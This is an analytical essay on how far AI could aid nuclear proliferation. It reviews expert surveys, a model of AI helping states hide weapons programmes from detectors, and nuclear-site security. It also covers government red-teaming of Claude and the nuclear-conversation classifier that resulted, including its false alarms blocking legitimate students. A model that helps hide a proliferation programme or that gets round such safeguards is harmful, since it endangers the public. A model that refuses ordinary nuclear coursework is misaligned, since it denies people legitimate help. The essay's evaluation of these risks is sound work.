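A common reassurance about nuclear weapons is that models trained on public text cannot have learned from weapons designers' experience, because that experience is classified. This argument has considerable merit. The tutoring study suggests that a model can extract unspoken expertise when it has records of experts at work, but the most relevant records of weapons design are secret. The public can read interviews in which American designers describe their judgement, but reading a description of judgement does not teach someone to exercise it.

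This argument applies less widely than it seems to. Dennis points out that weapons programmes also rely on tacit knowledge from older fields with an enormous public literature, such as chemistry and electronics. Secrecy does not stop a model from learning from that literature. If a crude weapon needs little of the laboratories' special judgement, which MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out, the missing records would matter mainly for sophisticated weapons. The argument also holds only if people cannot work out what they have not read, and Morland's article in *The Progressive* shows that they can, at least for a general idea.

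### The reply from mathematics

Recent models have made that assumption much harder to defend. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). Nobody had known this proof before, so no existing text could have contained it. Models that can do this are not limited to repeating what people wrote down, and anyone who argues that they lack the necessary data has to explain why these models could not work out trade secrets by reasoning.

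The definitions and what follows from them contain everything a mathematician needs to settle a question, and a computer can check the result. Alpöge's proof was written in Lean, a language in which a machine verifies each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A model working on such a problem can make thousands of mistakes and discard them all with almost no consequences.

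A question about the physical world may depend on facts that nobody can deduce. In early 1999 the Glasgow physicists spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a sapphire crystal that their Russian colleague had left them, without getting the result he had told them to expect. Collins reports that when they asked their colleague, he looked in his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. Better reasoning might have led them to suspect the crystal sooner, but someone still had to measure it or look up an old measurement.

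Weapons designers faced a more general form of this difficulty, because a computer code that matched past tests could still be wrong about the next one. Reasoning can narrow the possible explanations and suggest which measurement would decide between them, but it cannot replace that measurement.

### Working out an answer and finding out whether it is true

AI can therefore speed up the first part of this work much more than the second. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), for example, GPT-5 proposed changes to a common laboratory procedure that made it 79 times as efficient. This was a real discovery of something that documents had left out, but the model made it over several rounds in which a laboratory tested its proposals and returned the results. Without those results, there would have been no way to tell which of its plausible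 ideas worked.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which scientists reported heavy use of AI but less benefit in the laboratory. The survey, *AI in Science* by Codreanu and colleagues (2026), covered 637 British and American scientists. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

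A model that could predict experimental results accurately would reduce the need for experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI has started to test for this ability, using 21 results that academics have not yet made public. Even if the predictions were very good, a person would still have to decide when to trust them.

Trust also affects how long people persist. When an attempt fails, a novice cannot easily tell whether the advice was wrong or he carried it out badly. The Glasgow team had the same difficulty but kept going because they had watched the Russian physicist work on their own apparatus and correctly predict when a change would make things worse. They believed his result for a year before they saw it themselves. A model could earn trust in the same way, by correctly predicting what the user will see next. In the laboratory trial,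 however, people who had AI came to think less of its help between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### How far biology can stand in for other fields

None of these studies gives a figure that can be applied to nuclear weapons. The novices in the main trial had a complete laboratory, unlimited attempts and lawful access to every material they asked for. These conditions removed the material barrier and most of the organisational one, so the trial measured only what remained. The researchers warn that the results do not show whether anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

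The subject matter also differs, with opposing effects on how much a model could help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that metals behave more predictably than living things, so advice about them might work more reliably. But if a field is predictable, its textbooks may already be good enough, which would leave a model less to add. The novices who learned cell culture from YouTube could use videos that a huge community posts of its ordinary work. People in a secret field have no such videos. Their chance of success without AI, *p*₀, would be lower, which leaves more room for uplift, but a model would also have had less relevant training data.

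The trials also differed in whom they tested, which was novices working alone in the laboratory. No public trial appears to have measured what a model adds to the laboratory work of experienced scientists, or of a team of specialists who each know things the others don't. Such people could ask a model better questions and would catch more of its mistakes, and they are closer to what Taylor and his co-authors thought a group would need. No one has published a comparable trial with the models of late 2026 either, so the best laboratory evidence comes from models more than a year old.

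## What do assessments of AI and proliferation conclude?

Nobody can run a trial in which one team tries to build a nuclear weapon with AI and another tries without it, so researchers have asked experts for their judgement or built mathematical models to see what different assumptions imply. Most of the resulting assessments predict that capable states would gain more from AI than non-state groups. They differ on how much states would gain and whether other governments would notice in time.

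The European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024) argued that AI could speed up the development of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and help people who lack the necessary knowledge. In a study for NTI, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) listed greater risks of proliferation and nuclear terrorism among the effects of commercial technology, along with new opportunities for arms control. In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment held a panel on whether new technologies would make it easier for states to build nuclear weapons, which it presented as an open question.

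### An accelerator for those who already have the means

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports specialists' views on how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that works against such weapons, paid for the year-long study. The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed specialists, then used what they learned to write a survey of about 150 questions. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question, most of them from the United States and allied countries. People from government, universities and industry then discussed the answers at a workshop and sketched plausible scenarios.

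Most respondents thought AI could help with the computing side of weapons design if it had good data. They expected smaller gains in manufacturing and doubted that AI would help much with the most specialised parts. Most also stressed that scarce data, tacit knowledge, and the complexity and security of weapons production limit what AI can do. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It might speed up some of the work of a nuclear programme that already has material and staff, but it would not enable people to take part who otherwise could not. They also judge that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a programme.

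The experts distinguish between states and non-state groups largely because of their access to data. A rich state can train a specialised model on its own records, including classified ones, and pay specialists to check the results. A non-state group would probably have to use public models and commercial tools, and might not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Many of the experts remarked that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. This is a fair description of Libya, but it fits the Nth Country physicists less well, since they started out knowing nothing about weapons and taught themselves a good deal, though only on paper.

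Bajema and Zarka expect AI to do less for established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs, than for countries that are starting out. The largest gains may therefore go to states with moderate capability, which have enough engineers to use AI's advice but still have much to learn.

The study also gives unusual weight to intent, since a new capability does no harm if nobody wants to use it. Conventional weapons are usually easier for terrorists to get, and their effects are easier to control. The experts also thought most groups stick to methods they know. But intent depends partly on difficulty, and a government that has decided a bomb is too hard to build may reconsider if the work gets easier.

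The survey has several limitations. Its summary reports that "most respondents" agreed with a statement but gives no percentages, so agreement could range from a narrow majority to near unanimity. Bajema and Zarka sought out people who advise or support governments because they found much of the literature speculative. Such people know how weapons programmes work, but they may share the same assumptions. The study also did not test what any AI model could do. Bajema and Zarka warn that nuclear experts can become complacent about AI because the nuclear field changes so slowly, and this may be true of some of their respondents.

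### Does the verdict survive the models of late 2026?

The experts gave their answers before September 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Bajema and Zarka thought their assessment might date quickly and said three developments could overturn it. Robots might learn to do hands-on work. Models might master the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology. Or models might match human knowledge in every field and begin to advance science by themselves, which would reduce the tacit knowledge that a weapons programme needs.

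By December 2026 none of these had fully happened, but all were closer. Robots could pack car parts reliably but still struggled with laboratory work. Models had produced new mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but in the laboratory sciences they still needed people and equipment to test their ideas.

Some of the reasons for the 2025 verdict are therefore weaker now. One was that public models often invent facts. They still make mistakes, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the errors that had misled novices in the biology trial. Another was that a model is only as good as its training data. This is still true for test results that only a weapons laboratory has, but it applies much less to questions that a model can answer by reasoning. The most important reason still holds, because improving a model does not produce enriched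 uranium or plutonium.

This conclusion is strongest for non-state groups, because they lack fissile material. It is weaker for a state that already has the material but too few specialists, because obtaining material is no longer an obstacle for that state.

For such a state, a gain in efficiency can also be a gain in accessibility, if it reduces what a project needs to what the state already has. Suppose that a project needs 100 specialists and AI cuts the number to 50. A country with 200 specialists could already do the work and now needs fewer of them. A country with 60 could not have done the work before and now can, while a group with five members still can't.

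Concern has grown in at least one part of the field. In the summer of 2026, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, by Shaw, Herzog and Potter, said that whether and how AI companies release advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. Stephen Herzog had argued in 2025 that AI might make secret nuclear programmes harder to find.

### A race between hiding and finding

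He made that argument with David Allison in the 2025 article that treats proliferation as a race between technologies that help a state build or hide a weapons programme and technologies that help inspectors and intelligence agencies find it. Their mathematical model has five steps and covers only states.

The first step is an index of who is ahead. Allison and Herzog call it the Relative Advantage Index:

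RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P(t) is a state's ability to avoid detection at time *t*, in years, and D(t) is everyone else's ability to detect it. (This P is unrelated to the P in the earlier worked example.) P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at 20 − 50 = −30, and a negative number means the detectors are ahead. These starting values express the common view that detection currently has a comfortable lead, but the points do not measure anything in the world.

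Next, the ability to hide grows along an S-curve. It rises quickly at first and then levels off towards a ceiling of 120, because even excellent advice cannot remove physical limits on how fast a programme can work:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

The growth rate *g* differs across three scenarios. In "Limited AI", models stop improving much once they are about as good as a capable graduate student, and *g* is 0.23, which would double the ability to hide every three years if there were no ceiling. The doubling time is 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and seven months in "Transformative AI", which assumes that AI helps to improve itself.

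The third step covers detection, which improves in jumps. Allison and Herzog argue that companies improve AI continuously because they make money from it, whereas governments tend to improve detection after a crisis, as they did after inspectors discovered Iraq's programme. In the ordinary case, D gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, reaching 59. In the "moonshot" case, governments invest heavily and early, and D gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, reaching 82.

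The fourth step converts the index into a chance of detection. When the two sides are level, the detectors have a roughly even chance of finding a secret programme. With ordinary detection, a ten-point lead for the detectors raises that chance to about 98 per cent, and a ten-point deficit lowers it to about 12 per cent. The chance never falls below 10 per cent, because a secret can always leak.

Finally, Allison and Herzog assume that states make one attempt every twenty years worldwide, the rate expected if ten technically advanced states each had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in any year. In some runs they add "opportunism", which lets the rate rise up to fourfold once hiding has become much easier than finding. The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

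| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that heavy spending on detection would work well if AI improves at a moderate pace, and that spending early matters more than spending a larger amount. If AI improves very fast, they conclude, detection alone would fail, and governments would also have to restrict the technology itself or give states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons.

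### Where the percentages come from

Every number in that table follows from values that Allison and Herzog chose. They are open about this, and a note on the interactive version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility*, describes it as "a conceptual framework, not a forecast". The percentages show what would happen if the assumptions were true, but they are not evidence for those assumptions.

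Working through the equations shows that the results depend almost entirely on when the ability to hide overtakes the ability to detect, after which nearly every attempt goes unnoticed. With ordinary detection, the crossover happens after about six years in the Limited scenario, a little over four in the Disruptive one and just over one in the Transformative one.

The model's assumptions also largely determined that the moonshot would fail in the Transformative scenario. The ability to hide can rise to 120, while detection stops at 82, so hiding must eventually exceed detection if AI improves fast enough. Allison and Herzog tested other ceilings for hiding, but the lowest was 100, still well above 82. Someone who thought AI would help detectors as much as it helps the states they are watching would choose different numbers and reach a more optimistic conclusion.

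The moonshot's success in the Limited scenario is also fragile. At the end of year ten, the ability to hide is at about 80 and detection is at 82. If the ability to hide kept growing on the same curve, it would overtake detection about four months later. The investment therefore only delays the problem unless governments keep improving detection.

The assumed rate of 0.05 attempts a year has some historical support. Allison and Herzog count four secret programmes discovered between 1991 and 2024. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of about 0.06 a year. But the count excludes any programmes that were never discovered, and the model is meant for studying those.

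A state can also avoid detection and still fail to build a weapon, as Iraq showed. The index treats tools that help a state's engineers as tools that help it hide, though a tool can do one without the other. The two are related, since a programme with fewer people and smaller buildings is harder to notice. But an AI that explains physics well does nothing to hide a plant that produces fissile material.

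The exercise still has some use because people who disagree must state how fast they think each side will improve. It also shows why the timing of better detection could matter as much as its quality. However, it cannot be used for non-state groups, because it assumes attempts by states with advanced nuclear industries, and non-state groups would not be building the large plants that detectors mostly look for.

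### Can governments absorb the help?

Montgomery, who found that Khan's customers gained little from what they bought, doubts that new technologies will change much. A technology has to reach new users, who must then learn to use it and fit it into the rest of their work. Programmes can fail at any of these steps, often because they lack tacit knowledge, suitable industry or competent management. Some governments also lose interest. Japan, Sweden and Switzerland looked into nuclear weapons but went no further, apparently because they had no clear motive.

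Even if a state succeeds in using a new technology, other states react. They tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's programme and again after exposing Khan's network. Montgomery borrows the term "quasi-homeostasis" from the political scientist Robert Jervis for a system in which such reactions dampen change. He expects the net effect of new technologies on proliferation to be small over time.

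AI is only one of the technologies he considers, and he writes about it mostly as a tool for detecting proliferation. He thinks it is promising for this purpose but not easy to use. In one trial, software that searched news articles for signs of proliferation missed known cases. Officials may also distrust a system if they cannot see how it reached its answer, and a state could use AI to forge evidence that hides its activities.

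Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's historical cases involved equipment, whereas AI is a general-purpose product that businesses everywhere are already learning to use. A government may therefore find plenty of people in its country who know how to work with AI. They give the example of Ukraine, whose drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. They also expect AI to pass on tacit knowledge automatically, which would weaken one of the barriers that Montgomery's argument relies on.

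The reply is convincing about getting started, because almost any government can use a chatbot, whereas Libya could not run the equipment it bought. It is less convincing about the rest of the programme. Ukraine's hobbyists already had the skill the army needed, which was flying drones, but someone who uses AI to write reports has not learned to run a nuclear plant. Bajema and Zarka add that experts in AI and in nuclear engineering seldom work in the same teams and may find it hard to cooperate.

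Khan's network is also an imperfect guide to the effects of AI, because a user can ask an AI model for the reasons that Khan's plans left out. If the model explains them well, a state with competent but inexperienced staff could gain more from it than Iran or Libya gained from Khan. A state with very few engineers would still have the same problem as Libya.

The two sides differ most in how they read the same events. Montgomery thinks the response to Iraq and Khan shows that the system corrects itself, while Allison and Herzog stress that detection improved only after something important had been missed. Both readings are accurate. Slow correction was good enough when programmes took ten or twenty years, but it might not be if AI greatly shortened them. However, the slowest parts of a programme have often been building plants and producing material, which advice can speed up only to a limited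 extent.

### The same help for a state and for a group

The earlier worked example multiplied a group's chances of getting material (*m*), having the knowledge (*k*), and organising and finishing the work (*o*). The same calculation shows why AI could affect a state's chances so differently from a group's. In the invented figures below, the state already has fissile material and a competent organisation. AI raises the chance of having the necessary knowledge by ten percentage points for both, from 50 to 60 per cent for the state and from 10 to 20 per cent for the group.

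| | *m* | *k* without AI | *k* with AI | *o* | Chance of a weapon without AI | Chance of a weapon with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 40% | 48% |
| Non-state group | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |

AI doubles the group's chance of success and raises the state's by a fifth. But uplift is the difference between the chance of success with AI and without it, so the state's uplift is eight percentage points and the group's is one in 100,000, which is 8,000 times smaller. Two people could therefore look at the same numbers and report either that AI "doubles the risk" from terrorists or that it barely affects it.

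The comparison is between one attempt by a state and one by a group, and states rarely try. If a state like this one tried once every twenty years, as Allison and Herzog assume, groups like this one would have to make about 400 attempts a year for AI to add as many weapons through them as through the state. The gap could be much smaller with other figures, but closing it would take a very large change in *m*.

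A single estimate of the probability of success also understates what a state might gain from AI, because a state with enough time may be likely to succeed without it. AI would mainly help that state succeed sooner, leaving other governments less time to respond. A non-state group could also save time, but that would help little while it was still waiting for nuclear material.

### Could AI weaken the protection of nuclear material?

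All these calculations assume that AI leaves a group's chance of getting fissile material unchanged. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, and the Frontier Model Forum, in its *Research Update* (2026), question that assumption. The two reports are not independent, because both grew out of meetings of experts on AI and nuclear site security that the Forum and the VCDNP held in 2025.

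The Frontier Model Forum's preliminary conclusion is that AI is more likely to worsen existing threats to nuclear material than to create entirely new ones. Nuclear sites already have physical barriers and several independent layers of security, which substantially reduce the risk. The Forum considers access to material, rather than hazardous knowledge, the main bottleneck for anyone with malicious aims. It therefore suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do.

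Case Lackner and Kara similarly conclude that AI developers and nuclear security experts need each other's help to work out which risks are realistic, and will have to share responsibility for reducing them, but that most of the burden will fall on the nuclear side. They recommend permanent channels of communication between the two communities and security measures designed for a changing risk.

That conclusion is convenient for AI companies, whose association supported both pieces of work, but there are good reasons for it that have nothing to do with their interests. Better protection works against a thief whether or not he uses AI, and whichever company's model he uses. A country that gives up its last weapons-usable material has none left to guard. These are reasons to do more at nuclear sites, but they don't show that AI companies should do less.

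For a non-state group, a change in how well nuclear material is protected could matter much more than a change in what the group knows about weapons. In the earlier example, perfect knowledge raised the group's chance of success tenfold, which is the most that knowledge could add. Making material ten times easier to get would have the same effect, and *m* could still rise another hundredfold. Both changes together would raise the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Weaker protection would therefore also make any help with design more dangerous, because the group would be more likely to have material to use.

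This concern matters much less for states, because a state that produces its own fissile material has no need to steal any. For states, the main worry is that AI shortens the work after they have material, while for non-state groups, the main worry is that AI might help them get material at all.

Neither report measures whether AI has made nuclear material less secure. AI could also make it more secure, since guards and inspectors can use it too. Herzog has proposed a six-month trial in which the United States and China would test whether AI can improve the protection of civilian nuclear material, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Tools & Emerging Technologies*.

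## How is the risk tested and limited when the knowledge is secret?

AI companies decide how their models respond to questions about nuclear weapons, and to decide sensibly they need to know how much a model could help someone build one. In most fields, a company can find out by asking the model hard questions and grading its answers, but US law makes many of the correct answers about nuclear weapons secret.

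### An answer key that no company can write alone

Unlike most government secrets, Restricted Data is secret without an official deciding to classify it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* points out that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, even a student's independent work can be Restricted Data. The category dates from 1946, when Congress kept the wartime bomb project's rigid controls on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*.

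To test whether its model could solve a problem in weapons design, a company would need a written correct answer, which might itself be Restricted Data. The company could lawfully write a test from public information, but that would mostly show whether the model can reproduce published material. If the model produced something new, nobody at the company could tell whether it was a dangerous insight or a mistake.

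Federal regulations published in the eCFR let companies get permits for access to Restricted Data if they follow the Atomic Energy Act and the Energy Department's rules. But a permit holder could not publish the test's questions and answers, so outside researchers could not repeat it. Even a list of scores might confirm that some of a model's answers were right, as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* confirmed parts of Howard Morland's article.

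The model's own answers raise a legal problem too. Zhang and Henderson think a model that combined public sources into weapon instructions could well be communicating Restricted Data. Criminal penalties apply to people who intend to injure the United States, or have reason to believe the information will be used to injure it. AI companies have often warned that their models might become dangerous, and Zhang and Henderson suggest the government could cite such warnings as proof that a company had reason to believe its model's answers would be used this way. Being candid about the risk might therefore weaken a company's legal position. But their argument relies heavily on the Progressive ruling, which does not bind other courts.

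In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) write that AI companies lack classified intelligence about who might want such weapons and how they might pursue them. Governments don't fully understand what the models can do, and they cannot see the companies' records of suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson want security-cleared staff from companies and governments to work together. They also suspect that the lack of classified data is one reason some companies have retreated from their safety commitments.

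### What the NNSA did with Claude

Anthropic has had a partnership of roughly this kind with the NNSA, the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear weapons stockpile. Anthropic explained the partnership in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, writing that the information is too sensitive for a private company to easily assess the risk alone.

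In April 2024 NNSA staff began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make the model misbehave so that its makers could fix the weaknesses, and they later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the work took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed it was the first use of a leading AI model in one. This arrangement avoids much of the legal problem because government experts who already know the secrets can judge the model's answers without revealing the correct ones to anyone else.

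Anthropic's announcements describe the partnership and the tool it produced, but not what the red teaming found. The public therefore can't tell whether the NNSA's experts discovered something alarming or found that Claude 3 Sonnet knew nothing useful. The decision to build a filter suggests that Anthropic and the NNSA took the risk seriously, but a cautious agency might want a filter even for a model that had been no help at all.

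After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a secrecy level that let the company's staff see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the announcement on 21 August 2025.

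Ideally, each side would have checked the classifier against the other's data, but the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels for these prompts, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier before testing it again.

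### Missed requests and blocked students

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Since all its mistakes were missed prompts, these figures also show roughly what the test contained. If *h* is the share of prompts that were worrying, then

*h* × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962

which makes *h* about 0.73. In a test of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless.

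Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of such conversations would have about a 9 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80. Anthropic had also revised the system after earlier rounds of the same kind of test, so it might do worse on conversations unlike those in the test.

Even a small rate of false alarms matters because most people who ask about nuclear subjects have ordinary reasons. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations touching on the subject are worrying. A classifier that catches 95 of those but also flags 1 per cent of the others will wrongly flag almost 10,000 conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct.

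A company can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger signs of danger before the classifier flags a conversation, but it will then miss more of the worrying ones. The best balance depends partly on what a flag does. If it only prompts a second check, a false alarm wastes a little time. If it blocks the answer, a student may lose help with nuclear engineering coursework, which Anthropic gives as an example of what an overcautious system might refuse. An engineer whose legitimate work uses the same physics as weapons research may be blocked more often than a student.

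Real conversations were messier than the test. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Adding a second check is a sensible way to reduce false alarms without making the classifier miss more harmful conversations, though the second system can also make mistakes.

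Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged prompts from the company's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is mildly reassuring evidence that it catches what it should, but the red teamers had made their prompts worrying on purpose, so these may have resembled the artificial ones. Anthropic gave no detection rate for real users, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many worrying conversations the classifier missed. At that stage the company called the classifier an experimental addition and used it on only a percentage of Claude's traffic.

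None of these figures measures uplift. The classifier sorts conversations by topic, and the model might have had nothing useful to add, so catching 95 per cent of worrying prompts doesn't necessarily reduce the risk by 95 per cent.

### Nuclear risk in the companies' frameworks

The leading companies publish frameworks that describe which model abilities would require them to strengthen their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. They also publish system cards, which report how they tested each new model. Nuclear weapons have become less prominent in Anthropic's documents. A 2025 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for all four among its conclusions on whether to release the model.

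Version 3.0 of the policy is narrower in at least one respect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promises, whatever its competitors do, to keep certain protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May, lists chemical and biological weapons among the areas evaluated under the policy, but not nuclear weapons. The same is true of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September. That card is more than 200 pages long and has no section on nuclear weapons.

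One part of the September card could in principle apply to them because it addresses Anthropic's worry about AI that dramatically speeds up research in fields such as energy and weapons development. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not at that level because the model had not doubled the pace of the company's own AI research and could not replace its researchers. Neither finding is much evidence about nuclear engineering.

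The other two leading American developers had already taken different approaches in 2025. In April, OpenAI's framework moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tracks with formal thresholds to a list of subjects for further research. In September, Google DeepMind's framework kept nuclear risk under a single threshold covering all four kinds of weapon. A model could reach that threshold through its biology capabilities alone, so crossing it would not show whether the model could help with nuclear weapons.

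Anthropic's September card does report attempts to measure uplift in chemistry and biology. Experts worked with a version of the model without its usual safeguards and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search and 4 meant rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might have. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Readers can see the scale and the disagreement, but the ratings are opinions and, unlike the laboratory trial of novices, the exercise did not compare people who had the model with people who did not.

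In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant diseases, each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the plant disease specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that AI can make up for much of a missing speciality, at least when the task is to write a plan and the person already has a doctorate in a related field.

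The specialists still noticed small technical problems that the model had missed. Similarly, in the red teaming, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

The September card includes no comparable nuclear results, but the NNSA may have tested the model in secret. Anthropic may also have decided that biology deserves more attention because the materials are easier to get. The Frontier Model Forum says it is hard to identify nuclear knowledge that would be harmful by itself. It hopes to develop tests that need no classified information. Its work concentrates on nuclear sites, so these tests could show whether AI makes nuclear material less secure, but not whether AI helps with weaponisation.

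Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. A reviewer without a security clearance would not have access to the classified information relevant to nuclear weapons risk.

### When the model leaves the company

Anthropic's classifier can inspect conversations as they happen because Claude runs on computers that the company or its partners control. Developers of open-weight models let other people download the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Users can then run the model on their own computers, where the developers can't make them keep a filter switched on. The developers also can't see what users ask, so they can't notice a worrying pattern.

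Zhang and Henderson think the law might treat closed and open-weight models differently. If a company can stop a model from revealing nuclear secrets, perhaps only the answers would count as Restricted Data. If anyone can retrieve the secrets from public weights, some or all of the weights might be Restricted Data from the moment the model learned the information. The developer would then have created Restricted Data without knowing it, and could not take back any weights it had already released.

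It is unclear how a court would identify the relevant weights, because a model's knowledge is usually spread across many of them and a model might derive an answer that it never stored. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to say in advance when a model raises a nuclear secrecy problem and how a developer should check for one. They want these evaluations to cover open-weight models and systems that can do scientific research on their own. A large company may be able to resolve these questions privately with officials, but a small one may not know whom to ask.

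Developers can also leave sensitive material out of a model's training data, and this protection would remain in any copy of the weights. The Frontier Model Forum considers the approach promising but unproven. It may help less with nuclear weapons than with biology, because the most important nuclear secrets should not be in public training data anyway, and a model that can reason might reconstruct some of what its developer removed. Removing too much ordinary physics would also make the model worse at lawful work.

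It may also be impractical to enforce American secrecy law against a developer abroad. Anthropic has said it will share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies can build similar classifiers with the NNSA, but those companies do not have to build or run them.

Zhang and Henderson end by asking whether restricting information is still the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps. Control of fissile material is the obvious example.

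### "Security theater"

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the classifier achieves little. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* summarises her view that the company's promise is "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

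As she points out, it is hard to judge whether such a filter works. If nobody ever builds a weapon with Claude's help, the filter may have stopped would-be builders, the model may have had nothing useful to tell them, or they may have had no fissile material. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so a company could take credit for preventing something that would never have happened anyway.

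But she relies on the missing-data argument, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 have weakened. The argument still partly holds for the parts of weapons design that depend on secret test results.

A filter could be useful even if a model knows no secrets, because a novice may gain from a good explanation of public knowledge. Anthropic also uses the classifier to identify misuse, so a flagged conversation might draw attention to someone whose project would have failed anyway. In that case the classifier would make detection more likely without raising the knowledge barrier. How much more likely depends on what Anthropic does with flagged conversations.

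Anthropic's announcement presents the classifier as a precaution, because models are becoming more capable and the company needs to watch whether they provide dangerous technical knowledge. Anthropic does not claim that Claude could already help someone build a bomb. This is a reasonable argument for building the classifier early, since it took more than a year of cooperation to produce. But Anthropic does not say in the announcement how much danger the classifier removes, which was Khlaaf's question.

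Another worry is that such partnerships could give private companies sensitive government data. Anthropic says that for the classifier, the NNSA kept its classified information and prepared a list that it was allowed to share. Anthropic has described broader access in its work on the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, where it said Claude can access fifty years of the department's research and use it to help scientists.

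That does not mean that Claude has read weapons records or would remember them. A model can consult documents during a task without its developer training it on them. The distinction matters because the missing-data argument depends on weapons laboratories' records staying out of models that the public can use. Training such a model on those records would undermine one of the better reasons for thinking that AI cannot pass on designers' judgement.

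### Testing by consent

The partnership also depends on political goodwill. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude and the company sought assurances that this would not include mass domestic surveillance or the use of weapons without human involvement. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at the time, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

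The dispute had nothing to do with the classifier, which Anthropic had already built and could keep running. But Anthropic would need the NNSA's experts to judge whether a much more capable model had made the old list of warning signs obsolete. Companies and the public cannot rely on that expert review if an unrelated dispute can interrupt it.

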